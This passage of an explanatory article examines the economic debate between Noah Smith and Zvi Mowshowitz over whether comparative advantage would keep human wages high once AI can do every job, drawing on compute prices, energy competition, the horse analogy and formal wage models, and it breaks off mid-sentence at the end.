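# Zvi Mowshowitz's rebuttal of Noah Smith's comparative advantage argument for human jobs

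## What Smith argued, and how strongly

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (17 March 2024) that people could still have well-paid work even if AI did every job better than they could. He reasoned that limited computing power would go to AI's most valuable uses and leave other work to people. Zvi Mowshowitz replied on 21 March in the fifty-sixth weekly AI issue of his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. He accepted the economic principle behind the argument but denied that it would protect people's wages in the future Smith described.

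Smith was arguing against a view he kept hearing from engineers and investors in the AI industry. They expected automation to take over one task after another, crowding workers into the remaining tasks and pushing wages down. Once AI could do everything, wages would fall below what a person needs to live, and people would survive on welfare paid by the owners of AI.

Smith pointed out that the first part of this story has not held up well so far. After inflation, the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, even though machines had taken over a lot of work. He suggested that people had kept finding new tasks. But his case did not depend on that history. He granted that AI might one day beat people at every conceivable task, and argued that most people might still have good jobs.

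### Comparative advantage

A person has an absolute advantage in a task when they do it better than someone else. Smith also calls this competitive advantage. A person has a comparative advantage when they can do the task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. The opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the time, machines or other resources the task takes.

Smith's example is a venture capitalist named Marc who types faster than his secretary. Marc is also better at deals, so he has an absolute advantage in both. He still hires the secretary because typing letters would take time away from deals. Smith took the example from a textbook by Greg Mankiw, who took it from Paul Samuelson.

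Suppose, to use invented figures, that Marc makes $1,000 an hour from deals and can type ten letters in an hour. The secretary types five letters an hour and could earn $25 an hour elsewhere. If Marc types ten letters himself, he gives up $1,000. The secretary would take two hours to type them and give up $50. Both are better off if Marc pays the secretary between $50 and $1,000 for the job, or between $25 and $500 an hour.

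Even someone who is bad at everything will almost always have a comparative advantage in something, because comparative advantage depends on how their own skills compare with one another. Smith imagines being worse than everyone at everything, but slightly less bad at drawing portraits, which would make portraits his comparative advantage.

The principle shows who should do which task, but it is much less useful for working out pay. The most Marc would pay the secretary depends on the value of his own time, which is high because there is only one of him. If he could hire a second, equally fast Marc for $40 an hour, ten letters would cost him $40, and he would pay the secretary no more than $20 an hour. With AI in Marc's place, that limit becomes a wage ceiling, the most an employer would pay a person for work that AI could also do.

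Mowshowitz accepted the principle of comparative advantage. He called it standard economics and gave his own version, in which Alice is better than Carol at every job but has limited hours, so Carol still finds work and should be glad that Alice exists. He agreed that many people do not understand the principle and would benefit from learning it, but he did not think it answered those who fear for their jobs.

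### From the secretary to AI

Smith calls the limit on Marc's hours a producer-specific constraint, because it binds Marc and not the secretary. His argument depends on finding a similar limit for AI. The free preview of the 2024 post stops before he gets there, but Smith (2026), reposting *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, made the full text available. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may someday do every task better than people can.
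2. AI needs compute, the computing power it runs on, and the world has only a finite amount of compute at any given time. Human brains and muscles use none, so compute is a producer-specific constraint on AI.
3. Different uses of AI compete for this compute, and it goes to the most valuable ones. The real cost of an AI doctor is whatever the same compute could have earned in its best other job.
4. Employers therefore hire people for the remaining tasks, even though AI would do those better too.
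5. AI makes society so rich that customers can pay people well for this work.

For the last step, Smith imagines an economy growing by 10 or 20 per cent a year until output reaches $10 million per person, in 2024 dollars. Reaching that from the American level of about $85,000 would take roughly 50 years at 10 per cent and 26 at 20 per cent. He writes that rich people in such a society would not think twice about a $300 haircut or a $2,000 doctor's appointment.

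At those prices, a hairdresser who gave ten $300 haircuts a day, 250 days a year, would take in $750,000. That is a lot of money today, but it would be less than a tenth of average output per person in Smith's rich society. When Smith says jobs could be high-paying, he means what people could buy with their wages. Workers could still fall far behind the owners of AI, as he acknowledges later in the post.

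Smith does not yet give enough support for the second step. He writes that compute will always be limited, no matter how much people build, but this is true of any physical good, including very cheap ones. The secretary earns a decent wage because Marc's time is expensive, and people working alongside AI would need compute to be expensive in the same way. Mowshowitz agreed that a low enough limit on compute could rescue human workers, but he thought such a limit very unlikely.

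### Possible, likely or certain

How damaging this is depends on how much Smith was claiming. Near the start of the post he wrote that it was "possible — perhaps even likely" that the vast majority of people would have good-paying jobs, many of them similar to the jobs of 2024. After that he mostly said "possible", and he spent a section explaining that possible does not mean guaranteed. He noted there that comparative advantage began as a theory of international trade, and that economists have since found many other forces that affect trade. He also warned that AI might outbid people for energy, much as motor vehicles displaced horses. He concluded that if something besides energy limits the supply of compute, comparative advantage could keep people's living standards high without government help.

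Smith is more confident in the advice that follows. He sums up his post as arguing that technologists should "worry less about human obsolescence", and he suggests other worries. One is inequality, with a few owners of AI becoming quadrillionaires while doctors and hairdressers get a 10 per cent raise. Another is adjustment. If AI took over medicine and then, ten years later, became too valuable elsewhere to use for it, the medical schools would have withered by then. He also raises the possibility that AI will come to own its means of production.

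Mowshowitz was unimpressed by the first two. He saw no explanation of why it should matter that some people become very rich, and he thought a society with that much new wealth could easily afford the cost of adjusting. His larger complaint was that Smith was using a remote possibility as a reason not to worry. He would have agreed if Smith had claimed only that human jobs could survive in some "corner worlds" where AI was very capable and compute very scarce, but he called that outcome "absurd" as "a baseline expectation."

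Mowshowitz also denied that he was attacking a straw man. He cited a comment under the post in which Smith told a reader that no fall in the cost of compute, however large, could make comparative advantage go away. The comment is weaker evidence than Mowshowitz thought, because Smith added the condition that some producer-specific constraint must remain, and because his claim was about comparative advantage, which can persist at any wage, including one too low to live on.

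Smith seems to have been aware of the difference. In an update to the post, he recommended a formal model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. He wrote that wages in the model collapse suddenly, though not completely, when machines take over the last human task. As Smith reads it, people never become obsolete in that model, but a large fall in wages is hard to reconcile with the title of his post.

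### Smith's replies and the 2026 repost

Smith replied to Mowshowitz in a Twitter thread. In the following week's issue, *AI #57*, Mowshowitz (2024) reported that Smith had found his tone too aggressive. Mowshowitz disagreed and wrote back to clarify his positions. His account of the thread mentions no economic argument from Smith, so it does not show whether Smith had an answer to the main objection.

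Smith explained his argument further in replies to other people. In an email to the New York Times, apparently for Peter Coy's (2024) newsletter of 22 March, *Will A.I. Take All Our Jobs?*, he wrote that the future of human work depends on whether AI is allowed to consume all the available energy. If it is not, comparative advantage takes effect. Mowshowitz, who quoted the email, was surprised that he largely agreed, "at least on principle", but he criticised Smith's proposed limit on data centres.

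The other reply was longer. Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, emailed Smith on 21 March with an objection close to Mowshowitz's. Why would anyone who wanted to maximise wealth spend resources on keeping human workers alive, when the same resources could build more chip factories? After several exchanges, which Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he proposed a summary that both of them could accept:

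- If some natural constraint stops people from turning ever more resources into AI, there should be plenty of work for people.
- A law that limits the energy going to data centres would have the same effect.
- Alternatively, governments could share out the wealth, and people would not need jobs.
- Without any of these, a potentially large part of the population would sink into poverty.

Smith replied on 28 March, "Sounds right to me!" He added that the last outcome would also require AI to replace human skills in every area.

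So Smith had accepted a conditional version of his argument within two weeks of publishing it. When Newman asked whether it would make sense in the long run to keep investing in ways to turn energy into compute, Smith candidly answered that he didn't know, and that it depended on the technology. That answer is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with "perhaps even likely", because not knowing whether the constraint on compute will last means not knowing whether the jobs will last.

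In 2026 Smith endorsed the conditional version of his argument in a new preface to the repost. He wrote that most people had taken him to mean that human beings will definitely have plentiful, high-paying jobs, however good AI gets. He explained that he had actually said this is possible, and that one thing that could bring it about is a constraint on AI that does not apply to people. He allowed that someone who had read only the headline and the introduction might have missed this. Some readers may have been unable to read further, given where the free preview ends. Mowshowitz had clearly read further, since he quoted the passage on compute and went through Smith's list of worries.

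Smith is right that he never claimed certainty. The 2024 post has a section saying so, and anyone who attacked him for promising jobs forever was wrong about what he wrote. But the preface leaves out both the phrase "perhaps even likely" and the advice to worry less, which makes sense only if the good outcome is fairly probable. Mowshowitz's "baseline expectation" is somewhat stronger than Smith's wording, but it is a reasonable description of how likely the good outcome must be for that advice to be good.

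Smith also presented the compute constraint differently in the two versions. In 2024 he introduced limited compute as a permanent fact, though he complicated this later in the post by considering what would happen if energy were the only bottleneck. By 2026 he was asking readers to see the post as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. He therefore does not seem to be counting on scarce compute alone to protect human jobs.

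## Whether compute would stay expensive enough to support wages

Mowshowitz's main objection is that people can build more compute. In his example, Alice leaves work for Carol only because Alice's hours are limited. AI labor isn't limited in the same way, because people can run as many copies as they have compute for.

Mowshowitz agreed that a limit on compute could save human jobs, whether it came from a shortage of chips or energy or from a government cap, as long as it made buyers bid the price up very high. But he thought compute would have to become "many orders of magnitude more expensive" than it was in 2024, so expensive that most people could not afford a phone or a computer. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms improve every year. In the future Smith described, AI could make these improvements itself, and anyone who used it for this would make a lot of money.

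### The doctor and the engineer

Smith gave a numerical example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. One unit of compute, which he calls a gigaflop, can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. Anyone who used the unit for the appointment would give up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it makes sense to hire the human doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

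Smith's argument works as long as there is a $2,000 engineering job for every unit of compute. Mowshowitz agreed that a unit would then sell for a little under $2,000 and people would still work as doctors. But if companies keep building compute, the $2,000 jobs eventually run out, additional units go to less valuable work, and the price of compute falls to what the last unit can earn.

Suppose five hours of a human doctor's time can replace one unit of AI doctoring. An employer who can buy that unit for *p* dollars will pay the doctor at most *p*/5 dollars an hour. The employer also won't pay more than $200 an hour, because that is all an hour of the doctor's time is worth.

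| Price of one unit of compute | One fifth of the price | Wage ceiling per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 | $20 |
| $0.03 | $0.006 | $0.006 |

The AI is equally good in all three rows, and so is the doctor. Only the price of compute changes.

The assumption that five human hours can replace one AI unit favors the doctor, because a patient who needs one good diagnosis may not be able to get it from five mediocre appointments. With compute at $100, the AI appointment leaves that patient $900 better off, while the human one leaves them only $200 better off even if the doctor works for free. The doctor would have to look for other work in which extra hours can make up for lower quality.

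### What the three-cent gigaflop measures

The three cents in the last row is the price Mowshowitz gave for a gigaflop in 2024. It matches the low end of the November 2017 estimate that AI Impacts, a research group, added to its *Current FLOPS prices* (2015). In that estimate, a gigaflop is a speed of a billion arithmetic operations per second, and three cents is the one-off price of enough graphics chip capacity to reach it, excluding electricity and the rest of the computer. Spread over three years of constant use, that is about a ten-thousandth of a cent per hour.

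Smith's gigaflop is an invented unit that does an hour of a doctor's work. A real AI doctor would need far more than a billion operations per second, though nobody knows how many more. As a rough guide, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10 million to a billion gigaflops. At three cents per gigaflop, hardware that fast would cost between about $11 and $1,140 per hour if its price were spread over three years of continuous use. The last row of the table therefore illustrates how far a wage ceiling could fall, but does not measure how far the ceiling had fallen by 2024.

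This also weakens Mowshowitz's claim that compute would have to become "many orders of magnitude" more expensive, because the increase needed depends on how much compute a job takes, which he did not estimate. His other price is better evidence because it is for finished work. In March 2024, GPT-4, a leading model from OpenAI, cost $60 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Ten thousand tokens of medical advice would have cost 60 cents, though GPT-4 could not do a doctor's whole job.

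### Does abundance raise the price?

Johannes Hoefler, a reader, had already raised a similar objection with Smith. He asked why AI wouldn't become exponentially cheaper as demand for it grew, as microchips and solar panels had. Smith added a reply to the post, arguing that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which raises the demand for AI. AI's best uses then become more valuable, so diverting AI to anything else means giving up more. He concluded that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit, however cheap AI becomes to produce.

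Every running copy of an AI needs its own compute, so some commenters missed Smith's point when they replied that AI can be copied like a music file. If the world's richest person will pay $1,000 an hour to play a song and a neighbour will pay $1, the owner of the file can collect from both.

Another commenter had a better objection. Suppose it costs one cent an hour to run an AI that makes $1,000 an hour trading stocks. People will keep starting more of them, but the billionth one won't make $1,000 an hour, because there isn't a trillion dollars an hour to be made from trading stocks. When one more trader would earn less than an AI doctor, people will start running AI doctors instead, until one more doctor would earn less than a cent an hour. Human doctors would then have to charge less than a cent an hour to compete.

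Smith's answer to Hoefler overlooks that the opportunity cost of a unit of compute depends on the most valuable use that still lacks compute, which may be worth far less than AI's best use. Smith is right that a richer society would find more uses for AI, but whether that raises the price of compute depends on how supply responds.

Suppose the supply of compute is elastic and a unit costs $100 to produce, including a normal profit. If demand pushes the price up to $2,000, builders add capacity until it falls back to near $100, and the human doctor's wage ceiling returns to $20. If demand then doubles, they add capacity again, with the same result. If supply is fixed, extra demand raises the price instead, and Smith is right.

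Smith cites Rock's Law, the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that the supply of compute is hard to expand. But under Moore's Law, chip performance doubles about every two years. Over 20 years, a factory would become 32 times as expensive and its chips about 1,000 times as powerful. If it made the same number of chips, each dollar spent on the factory would buy about 32 times as much compute.

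Even if the supply of compute is elastic, people can earn a positive wage as long as their work saves some compute. But that wage could be too low to live on at today's prices, such as $0.006 an hour.

### The model both men cite

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task people can do. They divide work into small, unchanging tasks and rank these by complexity, meaning how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. In those tasks, one unit of capital produces exactly as much as one unit of labour. The tasks are complements, so having plenty of one barely makes up for a shortage of another.

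While many tasks still need people, labour is scarce and earns more than capital. Automation raises wages by letting plentiful capital do more of the work, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on, but the second overtakes it as automation spreads. In one example, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent.

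Investment pushes the other way, because more capital makes labour relatively scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and investment in four scenarios:

- Under business as usual, machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never reach the last one. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages rise with it.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse, before full automation arrives.
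- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

With the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls by nearly two thirds in both AGI scenarios, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. The economy settles into growing 18 per cent a year. After twenty years at that rate, output would be 27 times as large, and the wage would still be 0.5. This is a problem for the last step of Smith's argument, in which a very rich society pays people well, because the very rich customers in the model can get the same work from a machine.

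Wages fall before full automation in both of the model's AGI scenarios. Smith reads the model as showing a sudden drop at the last task, but that occurs in a limiting case in which investment always keeps up. He also says comparative advantage prevents a complete collapse, but once machines can do everything, capital and labour are equally productive in every task, so neither has a comparative advantage. People still earn something because an extra worker is as useful as an extra unit of capital.

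Smith's argument that AI-driven innovation could push wages up is better supported. Korinek and Suh find that if AI also automates research, rising productivity can raise wages even after they have collapsed. They think this effect is plausible, but expect scarce natural resources to limit it eventually.

Mowshowitz thought the paper's conclusions were obvious once its assumptions were explicit. Wages hold up if AI automates some jobs and leaves enough productive work for people, but they collapse if it automates everything. He added that they would probably fall below subsistence, though the model has no subsistence wage. He thought Smith's argument tried to escape this conclusion but followed the same rule, that people are all right if AI leaves enough work undone because it lacks either the ability or the compute.

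The main model can't settle the dispute over compute because it assumes that compute is in elastic supply. It treats all capital as interchangeable and lets people accumulate as much as they like. Korinek and Suh relax part of this in an extension where compute is a separate kind of capital. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, compute is scarce and earns very high returns. Investors then build more until it earns no more than other capital. This is close to Mowshowitz's view, though Korinek and Suh say it may take a long time. A later paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), models wages and unemployment only up to 2030.

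### Wages tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo generalizes the wage ceiling. He assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. In the long run, workers who compete with AI earn the price of compute multiplied by the amount needed to replicate their work. In Smith's example, that is one fifth of a unit at price *p*. People may keep other work that isn't worth the compute, but it pays less than this formula gives. Labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero because compute keeps growing without growth in the workforce.

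He also argues that comparative advantage doesn't keep AI out of essential work. If AI did some essential tasks and people did the rest, AI's output would keep growing while human output stayed the same, and the human tasks would hold back the whole economy. It would then be worth using AI for those tasks too. Similarly, in trade theory, when one country is much larger than the other, the large country makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

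Restrepo's model is more favorable to Smith in another respect, because total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in an efficient economy they must already earn at least that much.

This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models have different starting points. In Restrepo's model, the economy before AGI runs on labour alone. In Korinek and Suh's, workers start with plenty of capital and end up with exactly the wage they would earn without any capital. Restrepo's guarantee could therefore hold even if wages fell far below today's.

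Smith's example shows why there might be a floor. When the price of compute falls from $100 to three cents, the doctor's wage ceiling falls from $20 to $0.006, but the price of an AI appointment falls from $100 to three cents too. Five hours of work buys one appointment either way. Cheap compute makes people poorer only if they need things that don't become cheaper with it. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if output also depends on other finite resources, such as energy and land, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

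*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is more optimistic about physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, take machines a great deal of compute. The note argues that people could keep essential physical jobs for a long time, and forever if machines can never do them or if compute stops growing. Each of these conditions contradicts one of Restrepo's two main assumptions, and the second brings back Smith's fixed supply of compute. The note also says that Restrepo assumed all tasks take the same amount of compute to automate, but his model lets the amount vary.

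### Compute prices in 2026

Since Smith and Mowshowitz argued over prices in 2024, the cost of renting AI chips has moved in Smith's favour. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rents for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, were up 40 per cent as demand exceeded supply. IntuitionLabs found H100 list prices still rising at several providers in October, after declines in 2025. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rent was $3.53.

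Newer chips cost more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimates that the B200, a successor to the H100, rented for about $9.52 an hour in late November. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median advertised price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell. The mix of listings changes from month to month, and newer chips do more work per hour, so the rise for the newest generation overstates how much more expensive compute has become.

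These increases show that demand can grow faster than supply for a while, as in Korinek and Suh's extension. Their effect on wages depends on how many chips an AI needs to do a job. If an AI did the work of five people on a single H100 at $2.74 an hour, the wage ceiling would be 55 cents an hour. For the ceiling to reach $50 an hour, the AI would have to need about 91 of those chips to do the same work.

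The wage ceiling therefore depends on the price of getting a fixed task done, and that price can fall while chip rents rise. Econlib, an economics website, cites a finding from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. At that rate, a task that took $100 of compute would cost 36 cents two years later. For a person who needed five hours to do it, the wage ceiling would fall from $20 to 7 cents an hour. A 40 per cent rise in chip rents would raise it to only 10 cents. The figure is old and GPT-3.5 was weak by today's standards, so it is a poor guide to the cost of replacing a doctor, but it shows how fast a wage ceiling can fall once AI can do a job.

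The Econlib article questions whether such falls can continue. It calculates that today's transistors could shrink only about 140-fold before reaching the width of a single carbon atom, and it predicts that demand for compute will grow faster than costs fall. The rents of 2026 partly support the prediction about demand. The physical limit is less relevant, because chips did not become anywhere near 280 times denser between 2022 and 2024. Most of the saving must have come from sources that the size of an atom does not limit, such as better algorithms and smaller models.

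## Whether people and AI would compete for the same resources

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but people still replaced them with machines. The economist Albrecht (2026) reports in *You are not a horse* that the number of horses in the United States grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, farms had about 3 million horses and mules.

The United States had about one horse for every four people in both 1840 and 1920, even though railways spread across the country during the first part of that period. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes a similar pattern over the 600 years before 1900, first in England and later in the United States. Horses per person held steady or rose, while people repeatedly and wrongly predicted the horse's demise. This long record of surviving new machines did not guarantee that horses would survive the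 next one.

Smith himself brought up horses in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He wrote that their feed had become cheaper, but stables took up urban land and horses needed human care. Once motor vehicles arrived, owners had more profitable uses for that land and labor.

He thinks energy could do the same to people. They need energy, though not compute, and AI's owners might bid up its price until other people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. He gives two similar examples. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India, growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s. In both cases, richer buyers elsewhere outbid people who were no worse at their jobs than before.

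Smith gave two reasons to expect a better outcome with AI. The first was that most governments would limit AI's energy use or tax its owners before they let people starve. This assumes governments are able and willing to act, but India's colonial government did not prevent those deaths. The second was that compute might hit other bottlenecks before energy became the problem.

### Why an energy shortage would not help

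Mowshowitz replied that people also take space, calories, money and effort to maintain, and that much of this could go into building and running compute instead. He thought people would avoid this competition only if compute hit a hard limit of its own, for example if chipmakers ran out of neon or rare earths and could not find a way to use less.

Earlier in his reply, Mowshowitz listed an energy shortage among the things that could save human jobs. That is doubtful, given Smith's distinction between energy and compute. An energy shortage would raise the ceiling on human wages by making compute more expensive, but it would also raise the cost of staying alive.

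Suppose an AI needs 2 kilowatt-hours to do an hour of a person's work, and energy is its only cost. The person needs 10 kilowatt-hours for each hour worked, including food, heating and everything else. If energy costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an employer would pay the person at most 20 cents an hour, but the person needs $1. If energy costs $10 per kilowatt-hour, the most an employer would pay is $20, and the person needs $100. At any energy price, the person can live on the wage only if the AI uses more energy than they do. A neon shortage would be different because it would make chips more expensive but not food.

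AI's owners could already outbid most households for electricity. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, and ignoring other running costs, an owner would have reason to keep the chip on until electricity cost almost $2 per kilowatt-hour, roughly ten times what American households pay.

Households don't have to match that price as long as there is enough electricity for everyone. Smith, in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026), puts data centres at just over 7 per cent of American electricity use, though the share is growing fast. If power companies can keep adding capacity at a reasonable cost, competition between buyers will not push the price far above that cost. Compute was cheap under elastic supply for the same reason, but here the low price helps people.

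### What Rock's law limits

Smith cited the rising cost of chip factories, known as Rock's law, as evidence of a bottleneck specific to compute. Energy prices have not changed much over time, so he concluded that something else must be making the factories more expensive. He argued that these other bottlenecks, unlike energy, cannot be shifted between making chips and meeting human needs.

Smith is probably right that energy isn't the main reason chip factories are expensive. But under Moore's Law, computation can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, notes that the world's supply of compute doubles every few years.

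The other bottlenecks are also hard to separate from human needs. The engineers, steel, land and power that go into a chipmaking machine could have helped produce food or housing. If the next factory costs twice as much because it needs twice as much of these things, it takes twice as much away from everything else. Rising costs slow the conversion of resources into compute, but they don't stop it as long as compute is worth the expense.

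In his emails with Smith, Newman suggested that if the next generation of chip factory became too expensive to build, companies would presumably keep building the previous generation. Smith answered, "Yep." Rock's law could therefore slow improvements in chips, but it does not limit how many chips people can make.

### Why keep the workers?

To explain why anyone might stop supporting human workers, Newman imagined a "planetary overlord" who cares only about material wealth. The overlord could use a farm robot to clear land for a chip factory, put solar panels on farmland, use building materials to make robots, and power the construction with the electricity that lights people's homes.

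Newman agreed that compute is limited at any given moment, but in the long run the overlord can choose how much of it to build. Suppose a worker produces $25,000 a year and costs $20,000 to keep alive, while the same $20,000 spent on AI would produce $60,000. Keeping the worker then means giving up $35,000, even though the worker produces more than they cost. Comparative advantage can still show which job the worker should do, but it does not show that keeping the worker alive is worth the expense.

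Smith compared this to a standard example from introductory economics, in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. Economists can call even that outcome efficient, because helping anyone else would leave the owner worse off. Smith added that comparative advantage would protect people only if something limited how much compute the overlord could build. Newman's objection was about the long run, so Smith's "I don't know" did not answer it.

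Smith proposed limiting the electricity that goes to data centres, which he called "the one simple super-regulation" that would stop AI from crowding people out. He also suggested nationalising natural resources and sharing out the proceeds, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with oil money. He thought this would be easier than collective ownership of AI and have the same result in the long run.

The second proposal would work even if human labour became worthless. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy, the payment everyone receives would rise too, so people could keep buying energy without a wage.

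The summary that Smith and Newman agreed on included both proposals and the possibility of a natural limit on AI. Newman told Smith that he didn't expect a serious natural limit in practice. If Newman is right, people's livelihoods will depend on policy once AI can do everything.

### Limits on data centres

In his 2026 preface, Smith makes that policy central to his argument. He gives two examples of constraints specific to AI: limited compute, and legal restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. He says the two amount to the same thing. In August he called competition for natural resources "the real point" of the 2024 post.

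Smith is partly restating his original position, since his 2024 post already warned about energy. But in that post he called it an open question whether governments would need to act at all, and by 2026 he was asking for laws. He seems to have moved most of the way towards Mowshowitz's view on whether a natural limit will protect people, although he doesn't say so. He has not conceded that human jobs are doomed, because a legal limit would also satisfy his condition.

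Limiting AI's energy use is less like limiting its compute than Smith suggests. An energy limit would protect people's electricity supply better than their wages, because chips keep getting more efficient. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2024 that Nvidia was claiming its new Blackwell chips would be 25 times as power-efficient as earlier ones when grouped together. An improvement that large would let data centres do 25 times as much work on a fixed energy allowance. To keep compute scarce, lawmakers would have to keep cutting the allowance or limit computation directly. Otherwise people might have affordable electricity but no wages to buy it with, unless governments also shared out the income from AI, which Smith lists as another option.

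Smith supports limits in the long run but opposes banning data centres now. He argues that building them is the main source of American economic growth, and that people would lose jobs and retirement savings if it stopped.

*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict data centres in November, and a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour of data centres. Utility bills and pollution drove much of the anger, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), and opponents in an earlier Gallup poll also named water use. Some opponents also worry about AI taking jobs, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. But a local ban does little to make compute scarce if the developer can build in another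 town.

### Are people like horses?

In January 2025 Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, repeated his version of the comparative advantage argument. He expected human labour to keep its value because chips, data centres and power would always be limited. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #99* that the argument was valid within its bounds. He accepted that many people's work would still be worth something, but saw no reason to expect it to be worth much more than nothing, or enough to cover their upkeep. He wrote that this had happened to horses, because most of them came to cost more than they brought in and their owners could spend the money on other things.

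Mowshowitz also quoted AI researcher Davidad's rough estimate of what non-physical work might cost in 10 to 20 years. An AI doing a person's work would cost about 8 pence an hour for chips and 2 pence for solar panels, plus the rent on a fifth of a square metre of arid land. A person competing with it at 10 pence an hour would earn £1 for a ten-hour day.

Tabarrok (2025) answers in *What About The Horses?* that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task. People can therefore specialise where the lead is smallest and leave the rest to AI. He concedes that this alone doesn't guarantee good wages, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

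In one of his examples, an AI can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. People should certainly become economists, since the AI's lead is smaller there. But if the AI costs 10 pence an hour, nobody would pay them more than 5 pence an hour, so they could still starve.

Tabarrok also argues that people can use new technology, while horses can't drive tractors. Farmers still earn a good living although food has become cheap, because machines let them produce much more. This difference is important, but in the future Smith described, an AI could drive the tractor better than the farmer. To keep earning a good living, the farmer would have to add enough to what the AI and the tractor could do alone. Albrecht, who is also sceptical of the horse analogy, makes the same point about teams of people and AI.

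Finally, Tabarrok argues that people will own the AI and spend much of their new wealth on things that other people make. Albrecht illustrates this with an example in which AI takes 85 per cent of the economy. The other 15 per cent of spending goes to things like elder care and live performance, and human labour makes up at least 30 per cent of their value. Workers would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all spending. In Smith's imagined society, where output is $10 million per person, that would be $450,000 each.

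This is the best case for high wages after AI can do everything, but it depends on customers preferring a person even when a machine would do the job better. Some evidence suggests they might. In experiments that Albrecht cites, making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 per cent if a person had made it and by 21 per cent if an AI had. Nobody knows whether such preferences would support a whole workforce.

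Albrecht defines the horse outcome as no demand for human labour at all, which is a very high bar. Even horses did not meet it, since farms still had millions of horses and mules in 1960. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment. But no economic law ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them.

### Barnett's estimate

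Tabarrok says little about competition for land and energy, which is central to the case made by Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's newsletter. Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output.

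Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 per cent. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall by only half, because land is the only input that has not grown. Doubling A would then return wages to their original level.

Barnett thinks technology could well improve this quickly for many years, since AI would speed up research. But he doesn't expect that pace to continue forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI workers to the same land and energy pushes wages down.

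When wages fell below subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. But if AI can do the same work for less than a person needs to live on, people could starve without making labour scarce, and wages could fall to the cost of running an AI.

Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his guesses, not results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. The 20-year figure is compatible with Smith's "perhaps even likely", although a wage above subsistence can still be far from good. The 100-year figure is much harder to reconcile with it.

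Tabarrok objects that Barnett treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. They disagree less about the near future, since Barnett also thinks innovation could raise wages for a time.

### What a low wage could buy

Subsistence is not a fixed amount of money. If AI makes most things cheap, people could live on much less than they do now. Suppose someone spends $20,000 a year, of which $8,000 goes on things that depend heavily on land and energy:

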